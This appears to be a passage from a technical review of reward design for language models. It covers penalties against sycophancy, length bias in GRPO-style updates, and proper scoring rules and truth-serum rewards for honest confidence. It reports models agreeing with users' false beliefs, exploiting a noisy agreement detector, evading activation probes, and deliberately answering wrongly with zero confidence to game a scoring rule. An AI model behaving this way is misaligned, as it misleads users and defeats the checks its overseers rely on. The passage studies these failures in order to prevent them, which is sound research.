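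The learned reward can favour correction on average even when people prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction with probability 0.6, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward difference depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning, which are slightly negative.

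The theorem assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. If the preferences don't fit exactly, a positive bias still produces a positive reward gap when the bias is large enough compared with the error (Theorem 5).

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

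Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to look for such a bias in three sets of human judgements. They measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. So the bias the theorem requires exists in some data but isn't a general feature of human feedback.

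### Deriving the penalty

To stop the increase, Shapira and colleagues subtract λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the weight of all such answers by exp(−λ/β), so the probability of agreement after training is

p · exp(−λ/β) · m₁ / [p · exp(−λ/β) · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀].

Setting this equal to p requires exp(−λ/β) · m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = β log(m₁/m₀).

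If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training doesn't increase agreement and the penalty is zero (Theorem 6).

The correction is the smallest in a specific sense. Let q be the policy that training would produce without the penalty, and q′ the policy it produces with it. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, q′ has the lowest KL divergence from q. To prove this, they write the divergence of any policy π from q as

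KL(π ‖ q) = KL(π ‖ q′) + KL(q′ ‖ q) + (λ/β) · (agreement under q′ − agreement under π).

When the penalty is positive, agreement under q′ equals the starting level, so the last term can't be negative for any policy that meets the limit. The first term can't be negative either, so no such policy is closer to q than q′ is.

The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting but not the relative probabilities within either group. For example, if training has made clear corrections twice as likely as vague ones, that ratio stays the same. The penalty also reduces the original objective as little as possible. Any other errors in the reward remain, and the penalty can shift features correlated with agreement, as in the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

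The theorem guarantees only that agreement with false beliefs won't rise above its starting level. If the starting model agrees with 60% of them, the corrected model may too. The penalty equalises only the exponential averages of the rewards for agreeing answers and for corrections, so a persuasive agreeing answer can still receive a higher reward than a dull correction.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level. Under it, agreement can rise on some prompts and fall on others. Suppose two equally common prompts both start at 30% agreement, and the reward for agreeing is 2 points on the first and 0 on the second. At an optimization strength of 1, a shared penalty of about 1.2 keeps the average at 30%,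 but agreement rises to 49% on the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second.

### When the detector misses some agreement

The penalty requires a way to detect agreement and a way to know when the user's belief is false. If it applied to all agreement, it would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

Suppose the optimization strength is 1, the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Plain training raises agreement to

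0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) = 54%.

The formula gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and restores 30%.

Suppose the detector misses a quarter of the agreeing answers, perhaps because they only imply that the belief is right. These answers keep their full reward. With the penalty still at 1, agreement ends at about 38%, and the detector misses nearly half of it.

| Training | Agreement the detector catches | Agreement it misses | Total agreement |
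|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.5% | 7.5% | 30% |
| Strength 1, penalty 1 | 20% | 18% | 38% |
| Strength 1, penalty 1.85 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Strength 3, penalty 1 | 9% | 62% | 71% |

A larger penalty can bring total agreement back to its earlier level at strength 1, but the detector then misses two thirds of the agreement that remains. At strength 3, no penalty is large enough, because the model would still agree 68% of the time even if it never gave a detectable agreeing answer. A developer who relied on the detector would see agreement fall from 22.5% to 9% when it had actually more than doubled.

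Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector of agreement to be noisy, since a view can be implicit and neutrality can be hard to tell from mild endorsement. They warn that a model trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its errors.

### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

The researchers measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

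The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts, and the proportion was similar for all three reward models. Style may explain some of these higher rewards, because the instruction to support the user could also make answers more confident or encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone.

They then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The tilt came from answers that a different model wrote under special instructions, so this is good evidence that the tilt also applies to ordinary answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

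These experiments test the explanation for why agreement grows, but not the penalty. Shapira and colleagues say their work on the correction "remains theoretical" and leave its practical benefit to future research. No later work appears to have trained a model with the penalty from Theorem 6, so its outcome is "untested".

### A penalty based on a reward model's activations

Before the theorem, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Using about 400 examples, they trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a weighted sum of a reward model's internal activations. The probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

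A language model commented on poems after being told that the user liked the poem, disliked it or had no stated opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comments in the first two cases were more positive than the comment in the third. Sycophancy was measured by how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it.

With the reward model UltraRM, selecting the best of up to 32 comments increased sycophancy under the original reward and reduced it under the penalised reward. With a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, selection reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty made it fall faster.

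Papadatos and Freedman's experiment supports the general idea of subtracting a sycophancy score, but Shapira and colleagues go too far in citing it as empirical validation of their single shared penalty. The experiment doesn't test their guarantee or whether their correction is the smallest possible. Papadatos and Freedman chose the size of their penalty from the spread of the scores, not from the condition that agreement should stay level. They also applied it to matters of taste, where there is no false belief to correct. Because best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged, the model had no chance to learn answers that the probe would miss.

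A related method has worked less well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a direction for sycophancy from the activations of five reward models. The technique reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty but gave inconsistent results for sycophancy. They class sycophancy as a bias that a simple linear correction can't fix, which casts doubt on how well a single linear probe can detect it across different kinds of prompt.

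### Training against agreement and its detectors

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty for agreement. Their reward had five parts, one of which penalised hedging and endorsing the opinion the user had pressed on the model. The others rewarded accuracy, attention to the evidence and keeping the same position under pressure.

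In a separate test where the user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models but remained between 53% and 64%. Two other kinds of sycophancy, accepting the user's framing and accepting their moral judgement, did not improve. The test with wrong suggestions used the whole reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the agreement penalty. Removing the penalty for one model sharply raised the measure of general agreement but barely changed resistance to pressure.

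Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, come closer to testing a detector under optimisation. They studied the language model OLMo 3, which becomes more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged if it is trained with DPO on pairs of answers from a strong and a weak model. Fewer than 1% of those answers look sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that the choice of model to write the preferred answers can produce this behaviour. Sycophancy can therefore have sources other than visible bias in the comparisons.

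Penalising individual answers for their sycophancy scores did no better than training more gently. Fel and colleagues then penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction in its activations to distinguish preferred from rejected answers. This kept sycophancy at its starting level while preserving nearly all the benefits of the training, and it also worked on models of 13 and 32 billion parameters. The original probe's chance of ranking a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one fell from 98% to 93%, while a newly trained probe separated them perfectly.

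The failure of the penalty on individual answers doesn't contradict Theorem 6. The theorem assumes a reward applied to whatever answers the policy gives, but DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of answers, with almost no sycophantic ones to penalise.

A detector's accuracy also depends on how training uses it. In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues penalised a model for opening a forbidden file. When training could directly alter the activations that the probe measured, the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%. When the probe's score only changed the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. The model stopped opening the file in both cases, so a drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the behaviour has returned.

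Papadatos and Freedman's probe reads a separate reward model, which the policy's training can't change. The policy could still learn to write text that the probe scores incorrectly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes using averaged activations were easy to evade as answers grew longer during training. Papadatos and Freedman's probe averages activations the same way for open-ended answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes using peer-prediction rewards instead of a detector.

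## Removing length bias from the update rule

The formula that turns rewards into training updates can favour longer answers even when the reward does not depend on length, so changing the reward is not always enough to remove the incentive.

The best-studied case is GRPO on maths problems, where a program scores each answer 1 if its final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model in roughly this way, and the model's answers kept getting longer. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth came from GRPO's formula.

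### How GRPO weights each token

For each question, GRPO samples G answers o₁, o₂ and so on, with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Leaving out the KL penalty, training increases

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ].

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Clipping the ratio limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so each token in answer i gets a weight proportional to Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

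Suppose a model gives four equally likely answers to a question. Two are right, with 450 tokens each, and two are wrong, with 100 and 1,000 tokens. Half the answers are right, so the advantage is +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. GRPO divides the advantage by the answer's length, so each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in the short wrong answer and 0.001 in the long one. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short right answers over long ones.

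A long wrong answer can even become more likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if training could adjust each answer separately, an answer would gain probability whenever its weight was above average. The four weights are 0.0022, 0.0022, −0.01 and −0.001, which average −0.0016. The long wrong answer's weight of −0.001 is above that average, so the answer gains probability and the average length rises. Without the division by length, both wrong answers would lose probability equally, and the average length would fall because the wrong answers here are longer on average than the right ones.

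Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias, which gives some questions more weight than others. If the model gets a question right half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the same difference in reward counts 2.3 times as much. Very easy questions get extra weight for the same reason.

### The correction and its proof

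Liu and colleagues remove both divisions. Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses Rᵢ minus the group's average as the advantage and divides every answer's total by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed.

They call the result unbiased, meaning that the average update points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The proof starts from the standard formula for that direction. For an answer o to question q,

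∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(o | q)] = E[R · Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)].

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient involves no division by length. Subtracting a fixed baseline b from the reward does not change the average update, because the average of ∇log π is zero, as in the proof for decoupled approval. GRPO divides by the answer's length |o|, which turns the baseline into b/|o|. This differs between answers, so its contribution no longer averages to zero.

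The group's average includes the answer's own reward, so it is not quite a fixed baseline. But Rᵢ minus the group's average equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between Rᵢ and the average reward of the other answers. With eight answers, the expected update therefore points in the same direction as the true gradient and is seven eighths as large.

This claim concerns the expected training update and is exact only while the current policy is the one that generated the answers. Developers often make several updates from one batch, and the clipped ratios then make the result approximate. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO's token-by-token ratio as biased but low in variance.

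The code must also match the formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide by answer length, although the published objective doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text sequence has the same length.

### Results for length and accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO.

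Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train two larger or more specialised models. Compared with the untrained models using their best prompt format, average accuracy on the five tests rose from 38.2% to 51.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 33.1% to 42.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. These gains show that the corrected method trains models well, but not that the correction improves accuracy, because the comparison is with untrained models. They claim only that the correction saves tokens while maintaining performance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated one of its own experiments with the correction and found the same performance trends as with ordinary GRPO.

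### Averaging over tokens

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead of by each answer's length. Both wrong answers in the example then get the same penalty per token. The change is meant to let a model learn as much from each token of a good long answer as from each token of a short one, and to fully penalise long stretches of gibberish. The divisor still depends on the sampled answers, so one very long answer reduces the weight of every token in its group.

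The DAPO team added its changes one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model. Token averaging raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths contest, from 41% to 42%. The team valued the change more because it stabilised training and made length grow in a healthier way.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object in *Balanced Aggregation* that token averaging has its own bias. If wrong answers are twice as long as right ones, each supplies twice as many tokens, and pushing away from wrong answers dominates the update. This is a different sense of "bias", because the true gradient of expected reward also sums over tokens and so has the same imbalance. They want to balance right and wrong answers evenly, which is a separate goal from estimating that gradient without bias.

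Their experiments used two models and two training sets, giving four comparisons. At the best point in training, token averaging was more accurate than GRPO's averaging in three of the four. By the last step, GRPO's averaging was more accurate in three of the four. Their own method, which averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, finished ahead of both in three. The differences were mostly small, so a less biased update does not reliably give a more accurate model.

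### The length factor in GSPO

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

s = [π(o | q) / π_old(o | q)]^(1/|o|).

GSPO raises the ratio to the power 1/|o|, which keeps the result, s, from becoming extreme for long answers. But differentiating s brings the exponent down as a factor, so the gradient again contains 1/|o|. In *ReSPO*, Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) write out this gradient and point out that the ratio itself also depends on length. On the first update, when s is 1, GSPO weights tokens exactly as GRPO does.

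Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a model that reads images and text with GRPO and with GSPO under the same settings. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and collapsed to short ones under GSPO. They attribute the collapse to GSPO's clipping, which discards more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and among these the length factor favours short ones.

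Their correction multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the division by length. The average answer from a 7-billion-parameter model was 3,940 tokens long with the correction and 2,611 without it. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11,014 and 6,757. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was also higher with the correction, by 2.9 percentage points for the smaller model and 6.9 for the larger. Removing a division by length made answers longer in these experiments, but it made wrong answers shorter in those of Liu, Chen and colleagues. The division can lengthen or shorten answers, depending on how long the right and wrong answers are and how much each group counts.

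### What dividing by the standard deviation optimises

The second division has a cleaner interpretation. According to Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Davis and Recht proved in 2025 that GRPO optimises an arcsine transformation of expected reward. For a question that the model gets right with probability p, GRPO with large groups increases

2 arcsin √p

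instead of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the reciprocal of the standard deviation. Removing the division restores p as the objective.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated the effect on 215,608 maths problems with known success rates. The division raised the share of the training signal going to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simplified simulation with 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

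Both functions rise with p, so they favour the same answers on any single question. Their effects differ only when training must trade success on one question against success on another, and a designer might reasonably prefer the arcsine version. The same reasoning does not justify dividing by length, because that makes the update treat two equally wrong answers differently when their lengths differ.

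### Other causes of long answers

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones before this training begins. The table combines figures from Liu, Chen and colleagues with those from *R²PO* (2026), which measured a model before and after 100 steps of GRPO.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, untrained (characters) | 621 | 1,039 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from it (characters) | 4,965 | 8,206 | 1.65 |
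| Starting model in *R²PO* (tokens) | 212 | 281 | 1.33 |
| The same model after GRPO (tokens) | 212 | 295 | 1.39 |

DeepSeek's training made both right and wrong answers about eight times as long, and the ratio of their lengths barely changed. If the length factor were the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have grown faster than right ones. This is suggestive at best, because the trained model fails on a different, probably harder, set of questions. In *R²PO*, most of the length gap between right and wrong answers existed before training, and GRPO added about 14 tokens to it.

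Question difficulty can't be the whole reason that wrong answers are longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation because hard questions need more reasoning and also cause more mistakes, but *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sorted questions into four levels of difficulty and found that right answers were shorter at every level. In that study, training with checkable rewards did not lengthen either model's answers.

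The starting model also affects how much the formula matters. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with methods that divide by each answer's length. This model's answers to the same question varied widely in length, so the division gave them very unequal weights. Answer lengths varied much less for a model that had already learned from a reasoning model's outputs, and GRPO trained it without trouble.

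Some verbosity comes from the starting model. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning came after it had settled on an answer. For one small model, the share was 39.8% when the answer was right and 42.5% when it was wrong. That model had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, so the formula may still have indirectly caused some of the verbosity.

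Changing the training data can reverse the trend even when the formula stays the same. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder maths problems to the data for their image-and-text model, its answers grew longer under GSPO instead of collapsing. Length also depends on how many updates are made from each batch of samples. In preliminary runs by Nohara and colleagues, answers got shorter with many updates per batch and longer with only one.

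Nohara and colleagues also tried to shorten answers by training on only the eight shortest of every sixteen, but the answers became longer than without this filter. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong answers from training, so the model never received a penalty for them. GRPO's division by length weakens the same penalty.

### What an unbiased gradient rules out

Dr. GRPO guarantees that, on average, its updates add no length preference beyond any already in the reward. Individual updates can still favour long answers by chance. The guarantee held when tested, though the direct evidence comes from small models and maths problems.

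A reward that doesn't depend explicitly on length can still favor long answers if a model's right answers tend to be its long ones. Suppose a model gets more answers right when it checks its work, but also tends to repeat itself when checking. An unbiased update reinforces both the checking and the repetition.

The same reasoning applies to short answers. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to earn an above-average reward, and dividing by length strengthened the push towards listing too few objects. The developers adopted Dr. GRPO to remove that extra push. But an unbiased update can still favour short outputs as long as they earn more on average.

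A limit on answer length also makes the reward depend on length, because an answer that gets cut off usually counts as wrong. DAPO reports that ignoring such answers in training raised its model's AIME score from 30% to 36%.

An unbiased gradient also gives a model no reason to drop padding that carries no penalty. With token averaging and no length penalty, Nohara and colleagues' Qwen3-4B-Base model averaged more than 12,000 tokens per answer and scored 19.5% on the 2024 AIME. With a suitable length penalty, it scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens. On the 2025 contest, however, scores rose with answer length throughout the range they tested, so the best length depends on the task.

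## Scoring rules and games in which honesty pays best

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to admit that it is unsure, since a lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution. Designers can ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, but then they need a reward that is highest when the model states its confidence honestly.

### Proper scoring rules

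A scoring rule is a payment that depends on a forecast and what then happens. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces the idea with a weather forecaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 70% likely, and we pay them the probability they gave to the weather that occurs. On average, an honest forecast earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while claiming to be certain of rain earns 0.7, so the forecaster earns more by exaggerating.

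A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting your true belief earns more on average than any other report. One example is the squared-error score, also called the Brier score. Let c be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let q be the stated probability. The score is −(q − c)². If the true probability is p, the average score is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so an honest report is best. The logarithmic score, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, is also strictly proper.

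An honest forecaster still loses p(1 − p), which is smallest when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can change p, because the event is the correctness of its own answer. It can get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the squared-error score alone. The model learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to zero.

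### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues therefore add the two rewards together:

c − (q − c)².

They prove that, under this reward, the model scores highest on average for any given answer by stating the true probability that the answer is right. They also prove that, when the model states its confidence honestly, it scores highest on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

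The first property holds because stating a different confidence doesn't change c. For the second, an answer that is right with probability p earns p on average for correctness and loses p(1 − p) on the score, which leaves

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This always rises with p, so a better answer earns more. With the logarithmic score, the average is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which falls and then rises as p increases.

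| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, squared-error score | Average reward, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic version, if a model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model scores higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

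Damani and colleagues also prove when a proper score is safe to use. At any stated confidence q, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the advantage the score gives a wrong answer over a right one. For the squared-error score, this advantage is 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough.

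### Tests of the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so the model would often have reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also trained the model separately on maths problems.

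| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, after training on maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

With the logarithmic scoring rule, a model playing a guessing game that allowed it to decline soon declined almost every time. On HotpotQA, the model didn't fall into this pattern, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

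Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found the exploit on ordinary questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a similarly modified HotpotQA. One of their rewards doubled the weight of the squared-error score, which makes the average reward p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model should give up on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly.

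| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the two unsafe rewards, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, as the theory predicts, and some models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems, but the doubled score made almost no difference on an easier set. With the original combined reward, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of training on correctness alone on all four datasets. Damani and colleagues' theorem therefore held when tested, and rewards that broke its condition often led to the exploit it rules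 out.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy, and other tests have been less favourable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward. Compared with GRPO on correctness alone, this reduced calibration error on the 2024 AIME maths contest from 0.52 to 0.22, but also reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. Accuracy was also lower on the 2025 contest and all three coding tests, but slightly higher on three easier sets of maths problems.

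One possible reason is that p² is nearly flat when p is small. Raising the chance of solving a hard problem from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a correctness reward but only 0.0075 to the combined reward. A result from Tan and colleagues fits this explanation. One of their other rewards satisfies the safety condition but gives about half as much as the combined reward when p is small. On the harder maths set, it reduced accuracy on the easiest questions from 53% to 33%.

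Ma and colleagues give a different explanation. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the direction that most improves accuracy conflicts with the direction that most improves calibration. But they treat the model's accuracy as fixed in their formula for the calibration direction, although raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. If calibration error is the square of that gap, including this effect removes the conflict. Their remedy, which doesn't depend on the proof, is to reward the words of the solution only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. With this method, the model reached 41.6% accuracy on the 2024 contest, with a calibration error of 0.19.

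A model may also fail to respond to the incentive. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several lightly tuned runs with a reward of this kind on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%.

### How GRPO can distort a proper score

The theorem also assumes that training maximizes the average reward. GRPO breaks this assumption when a group of forecasts concerns the same uncertain event, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

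Suppose a model makes several forecasts, all near 80%, of an event whose true probability is 80%. The rewards are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. GRPO divides by this spread, so cases where the event doesn't happen get a quarter of the weight they should, relative to cases where it does. Training therefore aims for odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%, instead of 4 to 1. As the forecasts rise, the imbalance grows and the target moves closer to certainty. The ratio is the same for the squared-error and logarithmic scores.

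Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO made Qwen3-4B overconfident when they trained it with a logarithmic score to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.04 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, and accuracy stayed about the same. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every forecast to the lowest or highest value allowed.

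*AlphaBet* (2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two outcomes, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In its experiments with a 106-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events, the division steadily worsened the forecasts under both scores, mainly by making them too extreme. The scoring rule is still proper, but with the division the update no longer maximises it, so the combination counts as "premise failed". Removing the division fixes the problem, and Damani and colleagues had already left it out of their training.

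### Predictions that change what happens

Even with an unbiased update, the usual theory assumes that a forecast doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. The assumption is reasonable for a model's confidence in an answer it has already given, but not for a public forecast of a bank run, which may cause people to withdraw their money.

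Suppose publishing a forecast q makes the probability of a bank run 0.3 + 0.5q. A forecast of 60% is accurate, because it makes the true probability 60%, and its average squared-error score is −0.24. A forecast of 100% makes the true probability 80%, so it is wrong by 20 points. But its average score is better, at −0.20, because a bank run that is 80% likely is easier to predict than one that is 60% likely. The forecaster therefore scores better by exaggerating, which also makes a bank run more likely.

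In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the best-scoring report generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes after making it. If the forecast has limited influence and the event has two outcomes, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring report as close as they like to an accurate one, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also shows that proper scores can reward manipulation, and proposes a class of rules for two outcomes that avoids this in a model that includes audits.

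### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Scoring rules need an outcome to check answers against, which designers often don't have. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004 for surveys, scores people's answers against each other's. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted.

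This can favour honesty because people who hold an opinion have some evidence that others share it. They should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common that opinion is.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy use this idea to train language models. They sample 64 responses to a true-or-false question on which the user has stated a view. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how often people would answer "true". An answer's reward has two parts:

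ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) − KL(actual shares ‖ this response's prediction).

The predicted share is a geometric average over the group. The second part is a proper scoring rule for the predictions. Unlike a penalty on agreement, this reward doesn't require anyone to know whether the user is right.

They prove three results:

- If the rest of the group is honest, a response earns most by predicting the group's answers honestly.
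- In a very large group, an honest answer earns more on average than one that repeats the user's view. This is true if the other responses are honest, and also if some fixed share of them repeat the user's view.
- In a very large group, no shared rule for answering raises the first part of the reward above what honesty earns.

The proofs model each response as a Bayesian respondent with private evidence and a prior shared by the whole group. In the result about a partly sycophantic group, the predictions must also account for the sycophancy. If 70% of responses repeat the user's view but the group predicted 50%, that answer is surprisingly common and earns ln 1.4, or about 0.34, in the first part of the reward. A group that tells the truth also gets the same reward as one in which every respondent says the opposite of what it believes. An honest answer here is one that matches the model's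 own belief, which may be false.

In their main experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B and asked it 100 test questions with and without the user's opinion. The share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Results on four other small models were weaker, and on three of them the share of changed answers rose slightly under the ordinary prompt. Each result comes from a single training run. Mytsyk and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for groups of 64, or a proof that training reduces sycophancy.

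The researchers also compared four rewards that score responses against each other, using the same model and questions.

| Reward | Group size covered by the honesty proof | Pays more for rarer answers | Change in share of answers that flipped (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Very large | Yes | −19.0 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 3 or more | No | +11.3 |
| Randomised Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 3 or more | No | +0.2 |
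| Peer Truth Serum | Small groups, with extra conditions on beliefs | Yes | −15.0 |

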